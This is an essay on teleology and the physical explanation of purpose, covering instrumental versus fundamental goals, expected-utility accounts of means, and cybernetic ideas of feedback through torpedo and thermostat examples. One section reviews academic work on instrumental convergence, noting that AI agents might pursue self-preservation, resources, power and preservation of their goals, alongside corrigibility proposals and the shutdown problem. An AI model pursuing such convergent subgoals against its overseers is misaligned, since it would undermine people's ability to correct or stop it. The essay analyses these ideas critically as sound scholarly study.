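# Instrumental Goals, Fundamental Goals and the Physical Explanation of Purpose

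## Why purpose is a problem once behaviour is explained by physics

Teleology is the explanation of things by the ends they serve. Someone who says that a heart beats to pump blood, or that a swallow flies south to escape the winter, gives a teleological explanation. The word comes from the Greek *telos*, meaning end or goal. The German philosopher Christian Wolff coined it in 1728, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). People also use it for the supposed fact behind such explanations, that some things really do have ends. Biologists, doctors and engineers routinely explain things this way, while physics has mostly done without such explanations since the seventeenth century. Philosophers disagree about the significance of that difference, and in particular about whether a thing can have a goal when physical law already accounts for its every movement.

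Three cases illustrate the difficulty. The simplest is a marble released on the inside of a bowl. It rolls down, overshoots, rolls back, and after a few seconds comes to rest at the lowest point. Gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl account for all of this. The marble also ends up at the lowest point if someone releases it from another spot on the rim or flicks it after it has settled.

A homing torpedo picks up signals from a ship, such as engine noise, and steers towards them, so it turns when the ship does. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), called such a torpedo "intrinsically purposeful". They contrasted it with a gun, which a person may use for a purpose but can just as well fire at random.

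The last case is a bacterium such as *E. coli*. It swims in short, straight runs and tumbles between them, which turns it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the nutrient concentration around it is rising, so runs towards higher concentrations last longer than runs away from them, and over time it drifts towards food. Receptors, proteins and tiny rotary motors produce this behaviour.

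A torpedo homing in on a ship, a bacterium swimming towards food and a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl all obey physical laws, and a physicist with enough time could describe each without mentioning a goal. Yet most people would say that the torpedo is after the ship and the bacterium is after food, while few would say that the marble is after the bottom of the bowl. This distinction is hard to explain because the marble, like the other two, arrives reliably from many starting points and recovers from disturbances.

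Intuitions conflict about whether a bacterium has purposes. A report on biological agency from the John Templeton Foundation (2023) notes that people watching a film of living cells impose a story on the movements, and that the story feels dangerously anthropomorphic. But the report also points out that people readily accept that they have purposes themselves, and that it is not obvious why they should not attribute purposes to simpler organisms too.

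### Goals, functions and causes

A goal is the state or outcome that a system's behaviour aims at, whether or not the system reaches it. This definition only identifies the subject, because "aims at" still needs explaining.

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr pointed out in *The Idea of Teleology* (1992) that every process under natural law stops sooner or later. A falling stone hits the ground, hot iron cools to room temperature, and a rainstorm ends. Mayr held that such processes have endpoints but not goals, and that it makes no sense to ask what they are for. The marble would belong with them. Most people would agree, but the distinction still needs a reason. Mayr's was that an organism's behaviour follows a program, a set of coded instructions, and a stone's fall does not. The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels had objected that a stone's fall is just as predictable, so the stone could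 equally be said to have a program for falling. Mayr answered that his distinction did not depend on predictability. A program contains instructions for one highly specific outcome, whereas gravity acts on all stones alike.

A function is what a part or trait is for. Functions and goals often go together, but not always. Okasha (2022) notes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Goals belong to activities and processes, and to the whole organisms that carry them out. In the torpedo, the sensor has a function, while the steering has a goal, if anything in the torpedo does.

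Aristotle distinguished efficient causes from final causes. The efficient cause of a change is what brings it about, as a flick sets the marble rolling. The final cause of a thing or event is what it is for, as the heart is for pumping blood. Modern physics kept something like the efficient cause and dropped the final cause. The question about purpose is then whether final causes are an additional part of the world, a way of describing certain arrangements of efficient causes, or a mistake.

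### What it would be to naturalise purpose

To naturalise purpose is to explain it using facts that the natural sciences already accept. In biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), this means finding facts about organisms and their traits that make teleological claims true, without appealing to God or any other mind. The attempt could have three broad outcomes.

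One possible outcome is a reduction, in which a statement about goals describes the same facts as some longer statement that never mentions a goal. "The bacterium has food as its goal" might mean something complicated about how the bacterium would move in various surroundings. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), attributes a position of this kind to the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel. On that position, scientists may keep talking about goals but could in principle stop. A reductionist still believes that the bacterium has a goal, just as a chemist who identifies water with H₂O still believes in water.

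A physical explanation of purpose could end in elimination, the conclusion that talk of goals refers to nothing in the world. Okasha discusses the possibility that people project goals onto living things. Some who think so would remove such talk from science as anthropomorphic. Others would keep it as a useful fiction, because treating an animal as if it wanted something can lead a biologist to the right hypothesis even if the animal wants nothing.

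Alternatively, goals could turn out to be real and irreducible, which is the view Tugby defends. He argues, without appealing to a divine designer, that some things have real powers directed towards an end, and that these powers cannot be captured without mentioning ends. Whether this naturalises purpose depends on whether science already accepts such powers, which is disputed.

Calling a way of speaking indispensable is a weaker claim than calling it irreducible. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, calls teleological explanations indispensable in biology and also calls natural selection a mechanistic process that accounts for end-directed structures, and a reductionist could accept both statements.

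### Mayr's list of objections

Mayr collected the standard complaints against teleology in 1988, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them as four:

- Teleological notions are vitalistic: they posit a special life force.
- They require backward causation, since they seem to explain the present by the future.
- They are incompatible with mechanistic explanation, because of the life force and the backward causation.
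- They are mentalistic: they find the work of a mind where there is no mind.

Mayr's own wording is slightly different. Junger (1993) posted extracts from his work to an academic discussion list as *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*. In these extracts, the first objection is to any unverifiable theological or metaphysical doctrine, including belief in life forces. The objection about mechanism is that a special kind of explanation for living things would amount to giving up on physics and chemistry. Mayr was reporting these objections, and he thought that modern biology could meet all of them.

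Some of these objections matter less today than others. Vitalism has few defenders left, so few accounts of purpose are now open to the objection that they posit a life force. The objection about minds still matters, since a bacterium presumably has no mind, and anyone who credits it with a goal has to explain how something without a mind can have a goal. The conflict with mechanism, as the encyclopedia states it, depends on whether purpose requires a life force or backward causation. A harder version holds that physical causes leave nothing for a goal to contribute. The objection about backward causation has the clearest answer.

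### Why the goal is not a cause in the future

Suppose a torpedo turns left at noon in order to hit a ship, and hits it a minute later. If "in order to hit the ship" names the cause of the turn, then the hit at 12:01 caused the turn at 12:00. According to the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, whom Mayr quotes in Junger's extracts, an ordinary causal explanation cites something earlier than the event or simultaneous with it, while a teleological explanation cites a goal that may still lie ahead. Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) point out in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* that, for a future goal to be a cause, a state that does not yet exist would have to act on a present process to bring itself into existence, which they call physically implausible. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought this implication was the main reason teleology had fallen into disrepute.

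The answer starts from the fact that goals often go unreached. Babcock and McShea (2023) observe in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* that most acorns end up as food for squirrels, and that a lion misses the gazelle more often than it catches it. Tugby makes the same point about functions with the example of a knife, which can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything.

Suppose two torpedoes of the same build are chasing two ships along matching courses. At noon both turn left by the same amount. One hits its ship at 12:01, while the other runs out of power just short of its ship and sinks. Both turned in order to hit a ship, and that explanation is as good for the torpedo that sank as for the one that hit. But the torpedo that sank never hit its ship, and an event that never happens causes nothing. It turned because a signal reached its sensor and because of the way its steering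 gear responds to such signals. The same causes were present in the torpedo that hit. So in both cases the causes of the turn occurred at or before noon, and the teleological explanation was true without any later event causing the turn.

The signal and the steering gear produced the successful torpedo's turn, and it turned "in order to hit the ship" whether or not the later hit was also a cause. Logic alone does not rule out that the hit was an additional cause, which the failed torpedo lacked, but it would add nothing to the explanation.

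So when a goal explains behaviour, it must do so through some fact about the system's present or past, and accounts of goals differ over which fact. Okasha notes that two of the older accounts escape the objection about time. On one, an agent's intention comes before the act. On Mayr's, the program exists before the behaviour starts, so the goal "does not lie in the future". That objection is spurious, but a real difficulty remains. The torpedo that sank never struck anything, yet something has to make it true that its goal was to hit the ship and not to sink. Tugby grants that outcomes which never come about raise hard questions of this sort, but rightly adds that they are not questions about backward causation.

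Poręba (2024), in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, still argues that any account of teleology within a broadly deterministic framework requires backward causation. Anyone who holds this view has to explain what does the causing when the end is never reached. In the case of the torpedo that sank, there seems to be no good candidate in the future.

Babcock and McShea argue that goals are compatible with determinism, which they treat as true throughout their paper. It may seem odd to say that the torpedo was ever trying to hit the ship if past events and the laws of nature had already made it certain to sink. They consider this worry mistaken and trace it to the ancient quarrel between Aristotle and the atomists, who held that the world consists only of matter and void. The reply to the backward-causation objection does not need all of their argument. It requires only that failures occur,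 and deterministic laws produce failures as readily as successes.

### Ends from Plato to Darwin

The idea that things have ends began in two forms. In Plato's *Timaeus* a divine craftsman makes the world on the model of the eternal Forms, and the good that living things tend towards lies outside them. Aristotle placed the end within the thing itself, so that an acorn grows into an oak because of an inner principle of change, and nobody needs to have planned the result. In the seventeenth century Spinoza objected that the doctrine of final causes turns nature upside down, because it treats causes as effects and effects as causes. Someone who says that rain falls so that crops may grow does this by offering an effect of the rain as the reason for it. The objection is strong against final causes that are future events, but weaker against an inner principle that exists before the growth it guides,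 which is closer to what Aristotle had in mind. Kant later held that people cannot help understanding organisms as if they had purposes.

Until the mid-nineteenth century, the best available explanation of why eyes and wings suit their tasks so well was that God had designed them, as William Paley argued in 1802. Darwin's theory of natural selection, published in 1859, explained the fit by variation and differential survival, with no designer. T. H. Huxley thought on first reading it that teleology, as people commonly understood it, had received its deathblow. Others thought that Darwin had revived it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwin wrote of "final causes" in his notebooks and continued to use the term throughout his life. Mayr maintains that Darwin gave up teleology soon after he adopted natural selection and was merely careless in some of his later language.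 Most scholars agree that Darwin removed the external, Platonic kind of end from evolutionary biology, but they dispute whether explanations by natural selection are themselves teleological. Selection can explain how bacteria came to have receptors and motors that carry them to food, although producing such cells was not a goal of selection. Okasha points out that one can deny that evolution has a goal and still say that its products have goals.

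### Four separate questions

Arguments about purpose often go wrong because they confuse questions that need separate answers. One of these questions is which systems have goals at all. The torpedo seems to have a goal and the marble seems not to, so an account of goals must either identify the difference between them or explain why it is smaller than people suppose.

Even if the bacterium has a goal, it is unclear which goal it has. It might be food, a high reading on its receptors, or survival. These usually go together, but an experimenter can separate the first two with a chemical that triggers the receptors and provides no nourishment. The torpedo raises a similar problem. In the passages that Junger copied out, Mayr remarks that the naval officer who fires the torpedo, not the torpedo itself, determines which ship it goes for. If so, the goal may belong to the officer.

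Another problem is explaining what makes one goal serve another. A woman catches a bus to get to work, and works to pay the rent. Physically, the bus ride comes before the work and helps to cause it, but one event can do this without happening for the sake of the other. Walking to the bus stop wears down her shoes, for example, but she does not walk there in order to wear them down.

Together, the signal, the steering gear and the water account for every turn the torpedo makes. This leaves open whether saying that its goal was to reach the ship explains anything more about why it turned, or only describes the same turns more conveniently.

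## Instrumental goals and fundamental goals

An instrumental goal is one that an agent has because reaching it helps to reach another goal. A fundamental goal, also called a terminal, final or ultimate goal, is one that an agent has for its own sake. For the woman who catches a bus to work, catching the bus is an instrumental goal. She would not catch it on a day when a colleague offered her a lift, and she would not wait at the stop during a bus strike, however badly she needed to get to work. She works to pay the rent, and pays the rent so that her children have a home. If someone asks why she wants them to have a home, she may have no further goal to give.

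Both definitions assume an agent that already has goals and beliefs. Explaining how a physical system could come to have them is harder. Any physical account will have to reproduce the structure of the relation between means and end, and that structure is easier to describe first in an agent whose goals are not in doubt.

### The dropping test

An agent drops an instrumental goal when she comes to believe that she will reach the end another way, or that the means no longer works. A fundamental goal doesn't lapse in this way, because it isn't a means to a further end. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes someone who wants chocolate and plans to drive to a supermarket for it. Driving requires getting into the car, which requires the keys, so the person pockets them. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate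 in the shop. The person no longer has a reason to drive, get into the car or carry the keys, but still wants chocolate and orders a chocolate pizza.

In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Joseph Raz (2005) makes a similar point about reasons. Someone with reason to visit a grandmother on Easter Island today also has reason to buy an air ticket. If an air strike makes the ticket useless, the reason to buy it disappears, but the reason to visit remains, even though nobody could act on it today.

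The test depends on what the agent believes, since a person who missed the radio report would drive to the shop as planned. It also assumes that the agent keeps track of why she is doing things, because people can keep pursuing a subgoal out of habit after the goal it served is gone.

Giving up a goal because other things matter more is different from dropping it in this sense. Yudkowsky imagines a case where saving his sister's life would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He would let her die, and weep, but her survival would still matter to him for its own sake.

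People are often unsure which of their own goals are fundamental. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may think that reducing crime is his fundamental goal, and realise only later that he wants less crime for the sake of people's lives and happiness. Yudkowsky suggests asking what one would do in imagined dilemmas, though he warns that a badly chosen dilemma can mislead.

### Usefulness as a difference in expected utility

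Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, makes this more exact. A utility function U assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An outcome is a complete course of events, so "the sister recovers and a black hole swallows the Earth" is a single outcome with a single utility. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In Yudkowsky's example, the sister has pneumonia, and U is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3.

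The instrumental value of an event e is the difference that e makes to expected utility:

E[U | e] − E[U | not e]

For the penicillin, this comes to 0.6. Someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would give it a negative value, even though U had not changed.

The same formula shows why driving to the shop for chocolate becomes pointless once the person has eaten some. Let U be 1 if the person eats chocolate this evening, however much, and 0 otherwise. Suppose driving to the shop gives a 0.9 chance of chocolate, and staying at home gives a 0.1 chance because a housemate sometimes brings some back.

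| Situation | E[U \| drive] | E[U \| no drive] | Value of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop has chocolate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The earthquake has destroyed it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A delivery is certain to arrive | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Eating chocolate is worth 1 in every row. In the second row, the means no longer works, and in the third, the person will eat chocolate without it.

Adding up the values of the steps in a plan gives a meaningless total. Suppose the person will drive if she finds her keys and gets into the car, and cannot drive otherwise. Then finding the keys raises the expected utility from 0.1 to 0.9, and so do getting into the car and driving. Each step has a value of 0.8. The three values add up to 2.4, even though U can never exceed 1, because the sum counts one helping of chocolate three times. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry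 on a reference site about AI alignment, explains that instrumental value depends on an event's future, so events that share a future may share the same good.

The formula must be read causally. The drive also wears down the tyres, and if the tyres wear down only when she drives, the chance of chocolate is 0.9 given worn tyres and 0.1 given unworn ones. Tyre wear would then also score 0.8, although it does nothing to obtain chocolate. To exclude it, the probabilities must describe what would happen if someone brought the event about. Filing down the tyres in the garage would not make chocolate more likely, so tyre wear would score zero. Even then, the formula measures only usefulness. A shop worker who restocks the shelves overnight makes chocolate more likely, but restocking is not one of the customer's goals. An event is an instrumental goal only if the agent pursues it because of the difference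 she expects it to make.

Yudkowsky points out that the simplest version of the theory, in which each action leads directly to an outcome, has no instrumental values. They appear when a planner notices that some intermediate state tends to lead to her end, however that state is reached. She can then aim for that state first and work out separately how to reach it. On this view, instrumental goals save computation, and a planner with unlimited computing power could do without them by evaluating whole courses of action.

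He also uses the difference between utility and expected utility to argue against the claim that everyone is ultimately selfish. A mother who dies pushing her son out of the way of a lorry does not do it to feel happy afterwards. A defender of the claim may answer that she acted on the importance she attached to her decision. But that concerns how she ranked her actions, while the claim is about which outcomes she valued. She valued her son's survival, not a state of her own mind.

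### Parts, specifications and mixed goals

Some goals look like means to an end but are related to it in another way. Playing the third measure of a sonata, for example, helps bring about a performance of the sonata by being part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that philosophers often count such parts as means too. For Raz, flicking the switch is part of turning on the light, whereas getting out of his chair is only something he has to do before he can travel to Oxford. The formula cannot distinguish parts from causes. Nobody can play the whole sonata without the third measure, so the measure scores as highly as any indispensable cause.

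Making a vague end more exact is also different from choosing a means to it. Someone who wants a proper holiday may settle on a week's walking in Wales. The walking would be the holiday, not a cause of it. Before she decides, it may be unclear what would count as success, in which case there is no definite U to calculate from. The dropping test can mislead here, because she might abandon Wales for Norway much as a driver abandons one route for another, even though the driver already has a destination and she is still deciding what her end is. Also, not everything a person does while pursuing an end is a means to it. *Rational Powers in Action III*, an essay on indeterminate ends, calls baking a cake a "gappy" action, because it takes time and the baker does other things along the way.

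A person can also want something both for itself and as a means, as the University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values* states in its definitions. Someone who cycles to work and loves cycling will probably keep riding after she retires, though less often and on prettier roads, because only part of her motive is gone. Here U already includes a value for the ride itself, so the formula adds the pleasure of cycling to its usefulness for getting to work.

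### Do ends give reasons for means?

A person who neglects the means to her own end seems to be making a mistake. Raz imagines a woman who has decided to buy a car and knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, but doesn't intend to ever make one. Philosophers disagree about what her mistake is.

One proposal is that reasons pass from ends to means, but simple versions of it fail. Suppose that a person ought to take a job in Alaska, and could either fly there or sail free on a merchant ship. If the flight costs more than the job pays, it is false that she ought to fly, although flying would get her there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several more cases:

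- Kenny has reason to bake a loaf and a cake for a display. A giant loaf would be a loaf, but it would use up the flour for the cake.
- Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and has to accept the commission first. If he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review.
- A doctor is certain to give a drug that will relieve a patient's pain. A further drug would neutralise it and then combine with it to relieve the pain anyway.

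The expected-utility formula handles these cases well. The extra drug, for example, would help cause the relief but still have a value of zero, because the relief would come without it. But the formula takes U as given, so it cannot settle whether a person has any reason to pursue a bad end.

Raz's principle is that anyone with an undefeated reason for an action has reason to follow any one of the plans that would make it possible. This reason comes from the action's worth, whether or not the person has adopted it as an end. For example, a mother who cares only about her career still has reason to buy food for her two-year-old. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) objects that views of this kind go wrong when several worthwhile ends exclude one another. A step that is necessary for an end, but not enough to achieve it, is pointless unless the person intends that end.

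If adopting an end created reasons, a politician who intends to stay in power, and believes he can do so only by killing his rival, would have given himself a reason for murder. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping. John Broome and R. Jay Wallace tried to avoid it by treating the requirement to intend the necessary means to one's ends as a requirement of coherence among attitudes. On this view, the politician must intend the killing, give up his aim of staying in power, or change his mind about what it takes, so he can satisfy the requirement without killing anyone.

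Raz replied that this does not work for reasons, because a reason to do something extends more readily than an obligation to each way of doing it. If a shop has two brands of milk, someone who ought to buy milk is not obliged to buy either brand in particular, but someone with a reason to buy milk seems to have a reason to buy each. So if the politician has a reason to make his attitudes cohere, he has a reason to do it by killing his rival. Raz concluded that when a person neglects the means to her end, her capacity to respond to reasons has malfunctioned on that occasion, but she need not have ignored any reason that the end created. He called instrumental rationality a myth, meaning that it is not a separate kind of rationality with its own reasons.

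Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, replies that Raz has not escaped the problem. If there is any reason to function properly, then by Raz's principle there is a reason to do whatever would count as functioning properly, which includes taking the means to one's end. Schroeder also distrusts the intuition that the murderer has no reason to buy poison, because very weak reasons sound like no reasons. For example, "You have a reason to eat your car" sounds false, but it sounds a little less absurd once the speaker adds that the car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron and that this is about as poor a reason as there could be.

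Schroeder's reply weakens Raz's case, but anyone who accepts it must grant that the politician has some reason, however weak, to kill. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz's objections are special cases of wider doubts about why anyone should be coherent, and most philosophers now see no special problem about means and ends. Raz's diagnosis that neglecting the means is a malfunction still matters for a physical account of purpose, because a malfunction requires a standard of proper functioning, and a list of causes and effects does not contain one.

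### The conditions that come with a subgoal

Yudkowsky points out that "getting into the car" is shorthand, since some ways of getting into a car, such as tearing the door off with a steam shovel, would ruin the trip. Wentworth and Lorell develop the idea in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*. They imagine someone whose only fundamental goal is to bake a chocolate cake, and who would not mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. He has no cocoa powder, so he sets out to buy some. If he smashes the eggs in his rush to the shop, he will have cocoa but won't be able to bake the cake. The subgoal of getting cocoa therefore has an unstated condition that he not make the plan's other subgoals much harder to reach.

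Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* expresses a similar condition in symbols. If an agent's utility U₀ counts paperclips and W₁′ is the set of all states in which it controls a lot of matter, its real subgoal is a smaller set W₁ within W₁′ for which E[U₀ | W₁] is high. Controlling matter that it can never turn into paperclips does not count.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a chef whose fundamental goal is a restaurant's long-term success. He doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow and he shares the kitchen with other chefs, so he has reason to keep plates clean and to put the eggs where the others will look for them. From this example they develop a much bolder proposal, that a mind might have no fundamental goals at all and simply avoid obstructing the subgoals that most agents share. They hope that an AI built this way would be "corrigible",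 meaning roughly that it would cooperate with people who want to correct it.

The condition on subgoals within one plan is hard to dispute, because a subgoal that wrecks the plan is no longer useful. The case for extending it to other agents is much weaker. Max Harms, who posts as Raelifin, objected that the chefs get along because they all work for the same restaurant, and that agents who know they share an end would coordinate anyway. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the chef might happily inconvenience a taxi driver in another city. Wentworth replied to Harms that the hope rests on the constraints, because if many different ends impose roughly the same ones, an agent could respect them without knowing which end they serve. Other readers doubted that these constraints would protect anyone in a conflict. One commenter on the post pointed to war and law enforcement, where the whole purpose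 of the subgoal is to obstruct someone else's plans.

### Different ends, shared subgoals

A missionary and a yacht collector may share no fundamental goal, but both need money and both need to stay alive. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some subgoals are useful for so many different final goals that agents of many kinds are likely to pursue them. The thesis comes from writing about AI. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) traces self-preservation as a shared subgoal to papers by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists self-preservation along with self-improvement, acquiring resources and preserving one's present desires. If the thesis is right, behaviour that looks like a drive to survive is poor evidence that survival is a fundamental goal, since even an agent that wanted only chocolate would have to stay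 alive to eat it.

An agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it is useful for one of its goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent usually has several final goals, and what serves one may not serve them all together. Someone who wants a yacht could work overtime to pay for it, but may turn the overtime down if they also want free evenings to sail. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support the alarming conclusions drawn from the thesis.

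More formal work supports a modest version of this claim. Gallow finds that even if a rational agent's desires are chosen at random, its choices are biased towards options that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires it has. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a shared subgoal. But he thinks the claim may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which options give an agent more power without knowing its final goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

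*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not forbid an agent to give up a goal. The usual argument for goal preservation is that an agent who stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about, so a rational agent will guard its goals against change. The paper accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but argues that giving one up is not a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has. Before the change, the agent has not yet failed, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own.

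A critic quoted in an online discussion of the paper responded with a simplified version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she does not press a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight, and she knows that the wall will then stay unfinished. She decides not to press it. The critic argues that she is irrational when she makes this decision, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is rejecting a necessary means to it.

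The critic seems right about Marian. Her goal concerns the wall, and U assigns a value to a blue wall on the second day whether or not she still cares about it then. Pressing the button has positive instrumental value according to the U she has on the first day. The objection is more persuasive for goals that are conditional on wanting. The same discussion mentions Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up this goal on Monday night and declines a friend's offer of cake on Tuesday. If she only ever wanted to satisfy a taste for cake while she had it, she has lost nothing by her own standards on either day.

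## Goals as patterns of behaviour: feedback, plasticity and persistence

A person who wants chocolate or a blue wall has a goal because of that desire. A torpedo presumably has no desires, so if it has a goal, it must have it for some other reason. In the 1940s, several scientists and philosophers proposed that a certain pattern of behaviour is enough for having a goal, and that machines, animals and people all show this pattern.

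The proposal grew out of a wartime attempt by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between the present state and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Their 1943 paper, which called the homing torpedo intrinsically purposeful, became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

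### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues considered only an object's input (the outside events that modify it) and output (the changes it produces in its surroundings), and ignored what is inside it. They defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. This definition is so broad that, as Taylor (1950) pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, a still object exhibits behaviour when others move around it, as a lamp post does when a car drives past.

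They narrowed down what counts as purposeful behaviour in steps, starting with the source of its energy. Only active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy for what it does, can be purposeful in this scheme. A thrown stone is passive because its energy comes from the throw, and a soaring bird is passive because its energy comes from the air. A marble in a bowl would also be passive, since its energy comes from whoever lifted it. The scheme would therefore exclude both the marble and a vulture soaring towards a carcass.

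Rosenblueth and colleagues called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal here is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but argued that purpose is a physiological fact, at least in voluntary action. A person who decides to drink from a glass selects that purpose, not which muscles to contract or in what order. This is a good reason to keep the concept of purpose, but it doesn't provide a way to test whether a machine such as a torpedo is purposeful.

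They denied that all machines are purposeful. People make clocks for a purpose, and a clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement has no final condition, since the hands pass noon and carry on. The torpedo counts as purposeful because its run has a final condition, contact with the ship. A thermostat never finishes either, though, so a clearer reason for excluding the clock may be that it does not correct itself. If someone pushes the minute hand back ten minutes, an ordinary clock stays ten minutes slow, whereas a torpedo steers back when a current pushes it off course. By this standard, a clock that resets itself by radio signal would count as purposeful.

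This kind of correction is negative feedback. Signals from the goal restrain output that would otherwise go past it, so the remaining error controls the behaviour. Feedback is positive when it adds to the input, as when part of an amplifier's output is added to its input. Rosenblueth and colleagues used "teleological" only for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is not quite consistent about whether purpose needs feedback. It states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, but then describes a class of purposeful behaviour without it. Its example is a snake that strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees after the strike begins could affect its muscles in time. Perhaps the idea is that the snake needs a signal from the frog only before it moves. But that signal aims the strike and does not correct it. Mayr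 also thought that goals don't require feedback. Okasha reports his view that feedback makes a process more precise, while the program that starts the process gives it a goal.

Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that chases a moving light may turn too far, receive a stronger signal from the other side, turn back even further, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, have a similar problem when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Although their method ignored internal structure, Rosenblueth and colleagues used it to suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback of this kind.

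The last division separates predictive from non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba follows a source without anticipating its path, but a cat runs towards where a mouse is going to be. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls the cat's pursuit first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path.

None of this conflicts with determinism, since deterministic laws can govern how the torpedo's error moves its rudder. A shell can obey deterministic laws too, but its error doesn't feed back into its course. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore contrasted teleology with non-teleology rather than with determinism. Rosenblueth and Wiener defended their criteria against Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they imagined a car following a man along a road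 to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and mechanical controls guided the car instead of a driver.

### A thermostat in numbers

Let T be the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius, T_out the temperature outside, and dT/dt the rate at which the room warms, in degrees per hour. Suppose that

dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out) + 0.9(20 − T)

The first term describes heat leaking through the walls. The room loses a tenth of a degree per hour for each degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. The second term describes a heater with its dial at 20°C, which works harder the further the room falls short. (Most household thermostats simply switch a boiler on and off, but this version is easier to calculate.)

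The room settles at T = 18 + 0.1 × T_out, where the two terms cancel. When it is 0°C outside, the room settles at 18°C, where the leak cools it and the heater warms it by 1.8 degrees per hour. When it is −10°C outside, the room settles at 17°C, and both rates are 2.7 degrees per hour.

| Outside | With the thermostat | Heater stuck at 1.8 | No heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 18°C | 18°C | 0°C |
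| −10°C | 17°C | 8°C | −10°C |
| −20°C | 16°C | −2°C | −20°C |

When the temperature outside drops by ten degrees, the room cools by one degree with the thermostat and by ten degrees without it. The room settles at the same temperature whether it starts at 5°C or at 15°C, and the remaining gap to that temperature shrinks by about 63 per cent every hour.

Yet the room settles at 20°C only when it is 20°C outside. If the thermostat's goal is the temperature at which the room settles, the goal changes with the weather, and if the goal is 20°C, the thermostat nearly always fails to reach it. It seems better to call 20°C the goal, because the heater stops at that temperature. But someone who recorded only the room's temperature, on days when it was freezing outside, would conclude that the goal was 18°C.

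A room with no heater or thermostat can obey the same equation if one thin wall adjoins a tank of water at 20°C, so large that its temperature hardly changes. Heat crosses the wall in proportion to the difference between 20 and T, and a wall of the right thickness warms the room at 0.9(20 − T) degrees per hour. The room then warms and settles just as the first one did, although it contains no sensor. If the first room has a goal and this one does not, the difference can't be in how the room's temperature behaves.

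### Nagel's definition

G. Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, among others, tried to state the pattern more exactly. They relied on two notions, plasticity and persistence, which *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) defines. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is *persistent* if, within some range of disturbances, it compensates and stays on course. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. A falcon is plastic because it can reach its prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it changes its flight when the prey moves.

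Neither definition mentions a purpose. This mattered to Nagel, who, as Patrick Suppes noted in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (1980), wanted to show that explanations of goal-directed processes in biology have the same structure as explanations in physics. But philosophers can use the concept of plasticity without sharing that aim. Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, starts from Braithwaite's version of the concept to define a kind of teleology that most physicalists would reject.

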